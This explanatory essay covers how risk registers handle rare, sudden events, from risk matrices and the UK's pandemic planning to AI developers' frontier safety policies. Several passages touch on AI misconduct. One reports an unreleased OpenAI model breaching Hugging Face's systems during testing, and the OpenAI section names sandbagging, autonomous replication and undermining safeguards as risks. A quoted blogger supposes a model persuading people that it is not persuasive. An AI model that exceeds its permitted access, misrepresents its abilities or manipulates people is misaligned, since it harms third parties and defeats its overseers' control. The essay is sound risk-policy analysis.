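# How AI Developers' Risk Registers Handle Sudden, Low-Probability Events

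## What a risk register is and where AI developers publish theirs

A risk register is a list of the risks an organisation faces, usually with an estimate of each risk's likelihood and potential damage, what the organisation does about it and who is responsible for it. Builders, hospitals, banks and governments keep them. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do not publish theirs, but they publish several other documents that together serve much of the same purpose. These documents cover risks as severe as a biological attack carried out with a model's help. Many of these events look unlikely in any given year, and some could happen with almost no warning. Registers tend to be weakest at handling events of this kind.

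### One row, filled in

This example uses a hypothetical wholesaler that keeps its frozen food in one large cold store, but the row is typical of a risk register.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The cold store stays too warm for more than six hours |
| Cause | The only compressor, now twelve years old, fails in a heatwave |
| Likelihood | One chance in ten in any year |
| Impact | Loss of stock worth £400,000 |
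| Controls | Alarm to two phones; service every spring; contract for refrigerated lorries within four hours |
| Residual risk (what remains after the controls) | One chance in twenty, with a loss of about £60,000 |
| Owner | Warehouse manager |
| Review date | 1 March, before the warm months |

Multiplying the chance by the loss gives the row a value of £40,000 a year before the controls and £3,000 a year after them. *Assessing risk*, a paper from the Project Management Institute, a professional body, lists the usual steps in order: name the risk, find the basis for it, estimate its probability, work out the expected loss in money, and write a response plan for any risk that turns out to be substantial. The later steps depend on the probability, so assessors should ask where that number came from and how sure of it they are. The wholesaler has a fair answer, because compressors break down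 often enough for manufacturers and insurers to keep records.

Enterprise risk management covers the risks of a whole organisation together, so that a board can compare a cold store that gets too warm with a lawsuit or a fall in the currency. ISO 31000, a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives and describes a repeating cycle in which managers identify, analyse, evaluate, treat and review it. COSO, a committee of American accounting and auditing associations, publishes a framework that ties risk management to a company's strategy and makes the board responsible for overseeing it.

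### The public documents

The closest thing an AI company has to a risk register is its frontier safety policy, the published rules for how it handles severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had one by December 2025. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Most of the policies rest on threat models and capability thresholds. A threat model describes how a model's abilities could lead to a specific harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards.

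A system card covers one particular model, while a policy is general. In the card, the developer reports which tests it ran, how the model behaved, and what safeguards accompanied it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices with work relevant to biological weapons, tested how far it could automate the acquisition of a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. Anthropic also issues a risk report, a periodic assessment of the catastrophic risk from all its models together. A company can have several models running at once, and separate system cards do not show their combined risk.

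Developers may also describe risks in legal compliance frameworks and investor filings. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that covers, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. This framework can overlap heavily with the safety policy, but its purpose is to let the state hold the company to what it has written. In investor filings, a company that sells shares to the public must warn buyers about anything that might lose them money. If a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, a safety team would measure the impact as damage to a power grid or a hospital, while a shareholder would look at the resulting fines, lawsuits and lost customers.

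Most fields in the wholesaler's row have a counterpart in these documents. The threat model covers event and cause. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, analysts build a threat model by working back from a catastrophe to what a model could contribute, or forward from what a model can do to a harm, and the better exercises do both. Impact has a rough minimum of severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. For controls, METR found safeguards on deployment in all twelve policies and security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in eleven. Developers consider residual risk when they ask whether a model that has crossed a threshold is safe enough to release with its safeguards in place. Every policy has something on accountability,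 which corresponds to the owner field, and at OpenAI an internal group reviews and approves the threat models. Nine policies address the timing of tests, and all twelve provide for their own revision. These counts reflect only what companies wrote down, and a passage on accountability can contain little detail.

Estimates of likelihood are hard to find in AI developers' policies, and they are not among the nine recurring elements that METR lists. According to the Frontier Model Forum, AI developers have little historical data comparable to the component failure rates that nuclear engineers use, so their estimates are mostly qualitative, and the occasional number usually comes from asking experts. The policies instead use conditional rules, which require the developer to put specified safeguards in place if a model shows a particular ability.

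The conditional rule is attractive for rare events because it stays in force however small the chance was. The wholesaler, by contrast, might strike out a row because one chance in ten thousand is too small to bother with. But the rule works only if someone notices the ability in time, and it doesn't cover a harm for which nobody wrote a threshold.

### What stays inside the company

Developers don't publish their internal risk registers. Many have risk management policies that cover a wide range of risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and their safety frameworks are an additional layer for the most severe ones. The public mainly sees these frameworks. If an event is missing from a framework, the company may have overlooked it, judged it too mild, or put it in an internal register, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

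Outsiders also can't see the probabilities a company assigns in private, when it added each row, or which proposed rows a committee rejected. The rejected rows are probably the worst loss for anyone studying surprise, because they would show what the organisation thought too far-fetched. Outsiders can judge only whether the published rules, followed to the letter, would catch a given event.

### Wild cards, jumps and gaps in the list

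Futurists, who study possible futures for companies and governments, call a sudden and unlikely event a wild card. *Wild Cards: A Multinational Perspective*, published in 1992 by the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, the French firm BIPE Conseil and the American Institute for the Future, defines a wild card as a possible future event with "a relatively low probability of occurrence but a likely high impact". Hauptman and Steinmüller (2018) point out in *Surprising Scenarios. Imagination as a Dimension of Foresight* that the three organisations were mainly concerned with business at the time. The Copenhagen Institute's *Using The Future* (2025) adds that a wild card happens fairly quickly and with little warning. Wild cards can be good or bad, and the institute's past examples include the Wall Street crash of 1929, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the discovery of penicillin.

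The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies adds that at least one wild card is very likely to happen within ten years, even though each one is unlikely. Suppose a register lists a hundred independent wild cards, each with a one-in-fifty chance of happening over the decade. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87 per cent.

The 1992 definition is based on probability, which people who talk about surprise often confuse with discontinuity (a break from an earlier trend) and with absence from the risk register. An event can have any one of these properties without the others.

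A biological attack by a small group with a model's help is a fair example of an event that is rare but neither missing from developers' policies nor dependent on a break in a trend. Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's survey cover biological or similar weapons, and a model can cross the relevant threshold through steady improvement. An attack needs people who want to carry it out, the right materials and success at every step, so its probability in any one year may be low even once models are capable enough to help. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a risk can be credible though unlikely, and that the scale of some catastrophes justifies including low-probability scenarios.

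A capability jump is a discontinuous increase in what models can do, meaning one much larger than the earlier trend predicted for the same period. Suppose the length of task a developer's models can finish has doubled every six months for three years, and the next model, six months later, finishes tasks eight times as long. The developer's own researchers may still have thought this quite likely, because they had used a new training method and far more computing power and had seen the early results. Hauptman and Steinmüller allow for events that can surprise the public but not the people who planned them, by separating planned events, such as research breakthroughs, from unplanned ones, such as natural disasters.

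Even someone with no inside knowledge should expect a jump in capability if a company releases enough models. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model has a 15 per cent chance of landing far above the trend. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one jump in eight releases is 1 − 0.85<sup>8</sup>, or about 73 per cent. A company that lists "large jump in capability" as unlikely may be scoring the chance for a single release when it should be scoring the chance across the whole programme.

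So a capability jump is a wild card only for people who had judged it unlikely. Some futurists would rather drop probability from the definition. *Wild Cards*, a master's thesis on the literature (Silva, 2013), reports Elina Hiltunen's argument that rapid events with vast consequences qualify however likely they are. Her definition fits AI progress rather well, but the 1992 wording is more useful for studying registers, because registers rank events by likelihood and the problems start with those ranked least likely.

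Persuasion is an example of a risk that is simply missing from a developer's list. When METR published an earlier edition of its survey in March 2025, OpenAI's policy covered persuasion along with cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. By the December edition, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list, while Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation to its own. Manipulation by AI did not become improbable in those nine months, and it can do harm without a sudden jump in capability. OpenAI may well deal with it under other rules, but if its models became much more persuasive overnight, they would cross no threshold for persuasion in that policy.

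Other events are missing because nobody has thought of them. The writer Nassim Taleb calls such events black swans. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies distinguishes them from wild cards, which people can imagine beforehand, because black swans seem unthinkable until they happen. No register can contain a black swan. Hauptman and Steinmüller observe that an unknown stops being wholly unknown once somebody writes it down, so planners have to use invented substitutes. Some AI developers try to reduce these omissions by studying how people use their released models and by consulting experts in fields their current lists don't cover.

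Some events are left off a list because people thought of them but didn't believe they would happen. The futurist Oliver Markley's typology, which Silva sets out, includes a class of wild cards with high probability, high impact and low credibility. This class fits the 1992 definition only if "low probability" means that most people believe the event is unlikely, which is how Hauptman and Steinmüller read it. The Frontier Model Forum includes a credible pathway to extreme harm among the features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework, and it warns developers against becoming overly speculative. The warning is sensible, since a list of every conceivable disaster would be useless, but a likely event that few experts find credible could fail to meet the credibility criterion.

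## How registers score rare events, and how the UK's register missed the pandemic it got

Most risks in a register lack figures as good as those for the wholesaler's compressor, so assessors choose a band for likelihood and a band for impact, then plot each risk on a coloured grid called a risk matrix. This method works tolerably well for ordinary risks but badly for events that are both rare and severe. Gathering more data can seldom fix this, because so little exists. The British government's register is a good test case because a public inquiry examined it in detail after COVID-19.

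### Bands, cells and scores

*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) sets out the five bands officials use on each side of the grid.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

Likelihood means the chance of the event within five years, or within two for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, since those threats change faster. For impact, assessors consider seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and the loss of essential services. The score depends mainly on the most severe consequences. The assessor finds the cell where the likelihood and impact bands cross. By convention, the cells run from green, for unlikely and minor, to red, for likely and catastrophic.

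Many organisations also multiply the two scores. A risk with 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact gets 12, so it ranks above a risk with 2 and 5, which gets 10. But the scores are only ranks. On the British scale, the upper limit of each likelihood band is five times that of the band below, so moving from 2 to 4 doubles the score but raises the chance about twenty-five times.

Suppose an event that kills 100 people scores 3 for impact and one that kills 100,000 scores 5. If the smaller event has a 6 per cent chance, its score is 12 and its expected toll is six deaths. If the larger has a 0.5 per cent chance, its score is 10 and its expected toll is 500. The smaller event therefore ranks higher, even though its expected toll is much lower. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) includes this kind of arithmetic among 24 faults in the method, and recommends replacing matrices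 entirely with fully quantitative estimates.

Leaving out the multiplication doesn't solve the problem, because a single cell can hold very different risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the UK register counts an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. There is no higher band. An industrial accident that would kill 2,000 people and an engineered disease that would kill two million would both go in the cell for likelihood 1 and impact 5 if each had a 0.1 per cent chance of happening over five years. The expected toll is two deaths for the accident and 2,000 for the disease, but the grid doesn't show this thousandfold difference.

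That cell has no upper limit on damage and no lower limit on likelihood, so it can hold both a one-in-a-thousand event and a one-in-a-million event. Most wild cards would go there.

### When the worst risks are the least likely

The risk analyst Tony Cox analysed these errors mathematically in "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008). Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who thinks matrices can be useful, summarises Cox's main results. A matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and it can rate the smaller of two risks above the larger. If severe risks tend to be rare and mild ones common, it can do worse than chance.

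A small example shows how a method that uses real information can still do worse than chance. A firm divides likelihood at 50 per cent and loss at £500,000, with £1 million as the largest possible loss. It rates a risk "low" if it falls in the lower half of both scales, "high" if it falls in the upper half of both, and "medium" otherwise. For every risk the firm faces, the probability plus the loss in millions of pounds equals 0.75, so bigger losses are always less likely.

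A 35 per cent chance of losing £400,000 is rated "low" and a 10 per cent chance of losing £650,000 is rated "medium", although the first has an expected loss of £140,000 and the second only £65,000. The same reversal occurs in every such pair, because the risks rated "low" all have expected losses between £125,000 and about £141,000, while those rated "medium" all fall below £125,000. A manager who deals with the medium risks first therefore puts every pair in the wrong order, whereas choosing at random would get half of them right on average.

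The blog Eight to Late (2009), in a walkthrough of Cox's proof, points out that ranking errors can occur even when likelihood and impact are unrelated, and that in practice it is common for likelihood to fall as impact rises. Small floods outnumber large ones, and minor data leaks outnumber ruinous ones. In a passage quoted by the software vendor Wolters Kluwer, Cox did allow that matrices can be very useful when likelihood and impact rise together. A badly maintained machine might fail both more often and more seriously than a good one, and almost any method would identify it as the greater risk.

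A list of catastrophes probably leans towards the harmful pattern, because the severe risks left on it are mostly rare. Anything both likely and catastrophic would have happened already or forced somebody to act.

A firm that cannot survive a £650,000 loss has good reason to give it more weight than expected loss does, which in the example would favour the matrix. But in the catastrophic cell, the matrix gives the same score to a loss that would end the firm and a severe one that it would survive.

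### What twenty quiet releases can prove

A fully quantitative register needs a probability for each risk. An assessor can estimate the probability of a common event by counting past occurrences, but if an event has never happened, the record gives only an upper limit, which is surprisingly high when the record is short.

Let p be the probability of the event in each trial, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance at 5 per cent and solve:

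(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

The short form works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The result is a 95 per cent upper bound, which means that if the true probability were any higher, a record of this length with no events would occur less than one time in twenty.

If a developer has released twenty models without a capability jump, the short form gives a bound of 15 per cent and the exact formula gives 14 per cent. The real chance may be much lower, but twenty releases are too few to show that. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would take about 300 releases without a jump, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000.

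Even the 14 per cent bound is probably too low, because the releases aren't independent. A developer builds each model on the methods, data and hardware of the one before, often with the same staff. Suppose the twenty models came from four generations of training method, and that in any generation either every model jumps or none does. The developer then has four trials rather than twenty, and the bound rises to 53 per cent per generation. The chance may also change as the company spends more on computing power or lets AI do more of the research, so years without a jump under the old conditions are weak evidence about the new ones.

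Goodwin and Wright write in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* that past cases mislead when the system that produces the events has changed. Very rare events are also likely to be missing from the record, and people then treat their probability as zero or close to it. Fitting a standard curve to the recorded cases can make the estimates worse. Under the normal distribution that many financial models assume, the stock market crash of 1987 was a fall of 20 standard deviations, which should not happen in many lifetimes of the universe.

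Experts can estimate probabilities when data are missing, but they still lack feedback on whether their estimates are accurate. A forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on a tenth of those days, which anyone can check within a year. Nobody can check a one-in-ten-thousand forecast that way. Goodwin and Wright find basic weaknesses in every forecasting method they review, including statistical models, expert panels and prediction markets, and they advise organisations to protect themselves against bad surprises rather than rely on a probability.

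### When the safety argument is wrong

Some very small probabilities come from neither records nor opinion but from an argument, such as a physical calculation or a chain of reasoning about what would have to go wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that such a number holds only if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

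P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The argument gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the reasoning is right. Suppose that probability is one in a million, that arguments of this quality have a serious flaw one time in a thousand, and that the catastrophe has a probability of one in a hundred if this argument is flawed. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a million to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million. Further work on the original calculation would barely change the total of about eleven in a million, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

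A flaw rate of one in a thousand isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that medical journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if they all got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

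The problem also persists when the stakes are high and the physicists are good. In 1954 the designers of the American nuclear test Castle Bravo predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Ord and colleagues also examine the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some physicists had asked whether it could create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself, and an influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk being estimated. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark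 and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only observe a world that has survived. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, so the flaw was harmless, although nobody knew that during those five years.

If an argument puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, doubt about the argument raises the estimate, because the probability could be much higher but hardly any lower. Doubt hardly changes a moderate estimate such as 10 per cent, because a flawed argument might just as easily have overstated the danger as understated it.

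The complaint that P(X|not A) is a guess is harder to answer. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. I would not trust the formula to produce a figure for a register, but it works better as a check on an existing figure. When a row has a probability of one in a million, a reviewer can ask how often the kind of argument behind that figure fails.

A second argument helps if it could still hold when the first is flawed. If the two are independent and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the flaw term in the example drops from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million. Independence may be difficult for an AI developer to achieve. Two arguments that a model is safe are not independent if both rely on the same tests, because both could fail if the model can do more than those tests showed.

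### The pandemic in the register

British officials have assessed national emergencies in a classified document since 2005 and published a public version, the National Risk Register, since 2008. Baroness Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first from the COVID-19 inquiry she chairs, found that these assessments consistently treated pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk. A briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, put the chance of such a pandemic at 3 per cent in any year and the deaths in a "reasonable worst case" at 750,000. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 expected deaths a year.

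The estimate of 3 per cent a year was based on the three pandemics of the twentieth century. Three events in a hundred years are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent a year, so the estimate was uncertain but plausible. It implies a chance of about 14 per cent over five years. That was high enough to justify preparing, and the government had ranked a pandemic as the top risk in its register.

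The error was in how the assessments described the event. Hallett gives the following figures for their two scenarios for human infectious disease.

| Edition | Pandemic influenza | Other new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths; half the population ill | 200 deaths; 2,000 other casualties |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths; 30 million ill | 101 to 1,000 deaths; 2,000 to 10,000 other casualties |
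| 2019 | 820,000 deaths; 32.8 million ill | 200 deaths; 2,000 other casualties |

The assessment included an influenza pandemic that could kill hundreds of thousands and an outbreak of another new disease that could kill a few hundred. It had no scenario in which a different virus spread as widely as flu. The health department had based the smaller scenario on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that spread much less easily than COVID-19. Its expert committee on dangerous pathogens had called such an event likely, but had warned that it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that.

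The 2019 assessment's figures for influenza and other diseases weren't comparable. Officials left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because their effect would depend on the virus, but they assumed that basic contact tracing would contain outbreaks of other diseases. They were therefore comparing the harm from influenza before controls with the harm from other diseases after controls.

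The flawed-argument formula shows how much the assessment's death toll depended on that assumption. Suppose officials had given contact tracing a 99 per cent chance of holding an outbreak to 200 deaths and a 1 per cent chance of failing, with as many deaths as in the flu scenario. The expected toll would then have been about 8,400, more than forty times the figure in the assessment.

The register may also have relied on controls that did not exist. Between 2008 and 2019, its assessments repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett's inquiry asked for the plan, received only interim plans from two health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. Readers of the register would have seen both a small estimated impact and a reassuring reference to this plan.

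Hallett identifies other failures that a score for likelihood and impact would not reveal. Officials planned to cope with mass illness rather than stop the disease from spreading. They mostly assessed one emergency at a time, though a pandemic can set off an economic crisis, and so can the response to it. Nobody had assessed the risks of a lockdown before the government imposed one in March 2020, and national output fell by a quarter between February and April. The assessments also took too little account of people whose poverty or poor health made them vulnerable. And they were not linked closely enough to what the country could do, such as testing people on a large scale.

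Hallett rejects the description of COVID-19 as a black swan, which several witnesses and government departments used. She argues that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, another coronavirus disease that appeared in 2012, and calls its absence from the assessment a fundamental error. That verdict is easier to reach in hindsight. Experts across the Western world had agreed that influenza was the greatest danger, and Hallett thinks it still is. She faults planners for treating the leading scenario as if it represented all the others.

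Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the assessments from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that her staff did not have the capacity to develop many pandemic scenarios. She also argued that no government can plan for everything, so the aim was to build good general capabilities and adapt them quickly. That aim is reasonable, but the capabilities have to fit more than one scenario. Large-scale contact tracing would have been useful against many diseases, but planners who assumed that flu would spread regardless had little reason to build it. A reverse stress test, which starts from the failure and works back to possible causes, might have exposed the gap.

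AI developers could repeat this mistake with their threat models. A developer's policy may describe one way for a model to help with a biological attack, and the developer may design its tests and safeguards around that description. If the model helps in some other way, the preparation will not cover it, even though biological attacks are on the developer's list of risks and may be at the top.

### Volcanic ash and swine flu

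The national assessment did include a pandemic, but in 2009 British officials dropped disruption to aviation by natural disasters from it, despite warnings from earth scientists. In April 2010, ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed airports and stranded passengers around the world. The UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011) puts the cost to the British economy at hundreds of millions of pounds. The committee of MPs blamed a lack of scientific input and noted that the government's chief scientific adviser had little connection with the assessment.

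Officials also had formal rules for leaving events out. Hallett reports in a note that in 2014 and 2016 they excluded anything with less than one chance in 20,000 of happening in the next five years, and that in 2019 the limit was one in 100,000 over one to two years. In the example of a flawed argument above, the flaw term alone was one in 100,000, so evidence of that quality could never justify excluding an event under the 2019 rule, however low the argument's own probability estimate was.

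A year before the ash cloud, the register's method had erred in the opposite direction. Officials' reasonable worst case for the 2009 swine flu pandemic was 65,000 deaths. About 460 people died, according to The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs*. The worst case was never a forecast, but the MPs found that the public took it for one, and they wanted the government to emphasise the most probable outcome instead. A later official might well conclude from swine flu that severe scenarios cause false alarm, and from COVID-19 that they are essential. Publishing a range of scenarios addresses both concerns, but it takes more work and makes the document longer.

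### What officials changed

In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering carried out the first external review of the assessment, at the Cabinet Office's request. The academy recommended using several scenarios for each risk and not setting priorities mainly by likelihood, because assessors can rarely estimate likelihood with much confidence. Hallett agrees on both points. The 2022 classified assessment replaced the narrow pair of disease scenarios with more general ones. The UK government's *National Risk Register* of 2023, the first public edition to draw directly on the classified version, has an entry for volcanic eruptions. Since the *National Risk Register 2025*, officials have reassessed risks more regularly instead of waiting for one large revision.

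The UK government published the current edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. It lists 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Planners now prepare for "disease X", a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, which they rate as catastrophic and give a 5 to 25 per cent chance over five years. The old estimate of 3 per cent a year would fall in the same band, so the likelihood has hardly changed, but the event they plan for has. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the worst case now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. Expert panels with independent chairs review the risks, and the government has run its largest pandemic exercise.

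These are improvements, but some of the old method survives. Officials still write a reasonable worst case for each risk, and they still exclude "highly unlikely extremes" from it. Hallett had asked them to move away from relying on a single scenario of this kind. Many of the changes also follow events that have already happened. A global IT failure in July 2024 led to a new entry on digital resilience, and the power cuts in Spain and Portugal in 2025 informed the entry on a national blackout.

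The British system treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, the government's term for a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. Officials assess chronic risks separately from the acute risks on the matrix, and they ask the owners of acute risks to consider how AI could make those worse, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier. The chronic category suits AI's slow effects on jobs or public trust, but it is a poor fit for a capability jump that arrives in a single release, which would be an acute event.

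### The case for keeping registers

Registers are still useful, because most of what goes wrong in an organisation is fairly ordinary, and a rough ranking is often enough for that. If the wholesaler's compressor has a one-in-ten chance of failing and its car park has a one-in-ten chance of a minor flood, any sensible grid will put the compressor first for spending. Talbot finds matrices effective for getting quick results from a workshop and for presenting them. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who used data on infections from tainted blood to examine Cox's warning, accept that a matrix can help people discuss which risks are high and which are low.

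The quantitative methods that critics prefer are better where good numbers exist. For a rare catastrophe, they may give a false sense of precision, because an analyst must still estimate the probability from a short record, an expert's judgement or a fallible argument. A range such as "between one in a thousand and one in ten" would at least show the uncertainty, which a single coloured cell hides.

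Registers also give each risk an owner. In the British system, each risk has a government department responsible for assessing it and making sure that somebody has planned for it. If a risk has no owner, experts can share warnings about volcanic ash or a new virus for years while every official assumes that someone else is responsible. The owner's work can be useful even if the scenario is wrong, because different disasters have similar effects: backup generators help in a storm, a cyberattack or a solar flare. The UK government now plans for these shared effects as well as for particular events.

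But making a department responsible for a risk doesn't guarantee that the government is prepared for it. Severe solar storms, which can damage power grids and satellites, were missing from the national assessment in 2011 but are now in the register and have a responsible department. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) nevertheless found that central government did not fully understand how different sectors planned to respond to such a storm, or whether they had specific plans for one. Officials had done only limited testing of the plans through exercises.

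## Which events developers' safety policies list, and which they leave out

AI developers' policies set no minimum probability for the dangers they cover, whereas British officials used one to keep some events out of the national assessment. Each company has its own test for which dangers to include, based mostly on how severe a danger would be and how well the company understands it.

To compare the tests, suppose a new model can use a few million dollars and some ordinary trading accounts to plan trades that make several large banks fail within days, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. It can do this without breaking into computers, helping to build a weapon or persuading anyone. The model gained this ability from training on other things, and nobody at the company had thought to test for it.

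### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria for a Tracked Category, an area where the company tests new models and prepares safeguards.

| Criterion | What it requires | The bank-wrecking model |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe how frontier AI would lead to the harm | Passes, once somebody has the idea |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the danger | Doubtful |
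| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Passes |
| Net new | Nobody could do it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Probably passes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it | Passes, because the banks fail within days |

None of OpenAI's criteria is about likelihood. "Plausible" means only that a causal path exists, so a one-in-a-million disaster can qualify. In this respect, the criteria suit sudden, low-probability events better than the British rule did.

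The danger a model poses to banks is hard to measure. OpenAI could test the model in a simulated market, but it would have to show that success there closely tracks the danger to real banks, which might take months of work with people who understand bank failures. Nobody starts that work for a danger they haven't thought of, so a field without tests tends to stay off the list until somebody takes an interest in it, regardless of what models can already do.

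A danger that fails the criteria can still become a Research Category. The 2025 framework has five:

- long-range autonomy, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human direction
- sandbagging, where a model's test results misrepresent what it can really do
- autonomous replication
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological threats

For these areas, OpenAI commits to developing threat models, improving its measurements and publishing summaries where feasible. It sets no capability thresholds for them and lists only "potential" responses, such as making autonomous replication a Tracked Category.

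If abilities grow steadily, OpenAI has time to move a danger from the research list to the tracked one, but a sudden jump could remove that time. In 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach seems close to what OpenAI had described more than a year earlier as long-range autonomy. OpenAI's framework did address part of the danger. Cybersecurity was a Tracked Category, and the framework called for a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) for any model with high ability in a tracked area. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discloses that the company had not monitored every training and test run in which models used tools.

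In the same statement, from August 2026, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is rewriting the document, most of which dates to 2023. In September, OpenAI was still using the 2025 threshold to judge the hacking ability of its next model, Astra.

### Persuasion and the "unknown unknowns"

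In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) committed to tracking and forecasting catastrophic risks, including persuasion. The highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025, explaining that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions and "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, limits on using its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring of how people use them.

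OpenAI didn't specify which criterion persuasion failed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi concludes that it must be the requirement for instantaneous or irremediable harm. He accepts the reasoning behind that requirement, since there is less need to list a harm that people can deal with after it starts. But he argues that people may not want to undo the effects of a very persuasive model, because it will have persuaded them not to. It might also persuade them that it isn't especially persuasive. If he is right, persuasion could meet the criterion, and OpenAI misapplied it.

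OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company's practices fit new legal requirements. This framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for cyberattacks and weapons. But OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anyone who reads only one of the two documents will get the wrong idea of which dangers OpenAI considers.

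The 2025 revision also removed "unknown unknowns", OpenAI's category for dangers it had not yet identified. The new approach, as thezvi sums it up, is to "revise the framework once they become known". That could be adequate for a danger that causes small incidents first, but the bank-wrecking model's first incident might be the catastrophe.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the blog ailabwatch, is more positive about the revision. It praises the clearer structure and the prominence given to misaligned models used inside the company, which the old version covered in a single sentence. But it still calls the new framework "totally inadequate", especially for misalignment. The revised framework lists fewer dangers, though its thinking about some of those that remain is clearer.

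### Google's foreseeable paths

Google starts from the harm. Its analysts identify "the main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm, then work out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of which dates from April, uses the term Critical Capability Level for the point at which a model has those abilities. The levels cover four domains:

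- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- machine learning research and misalignment

Google picked the domains where early research suggested that serious risks "may be most likely to arise", which is a judgement about likelihood, although Google gives no number. Likelihood may also affect which paths to a listed harm Google examines, because analysts looking for the "main" paths could set aside an odd and improbable one.

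Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are unrelated to OpenAI's Tracked Categories. They mark lower levels of ability that could lead to significant rather than severe harm. Google has set them for weapons and for machine learning research and misalignment. They could help Google notice risks earlier in those domains, but they add no new domains.

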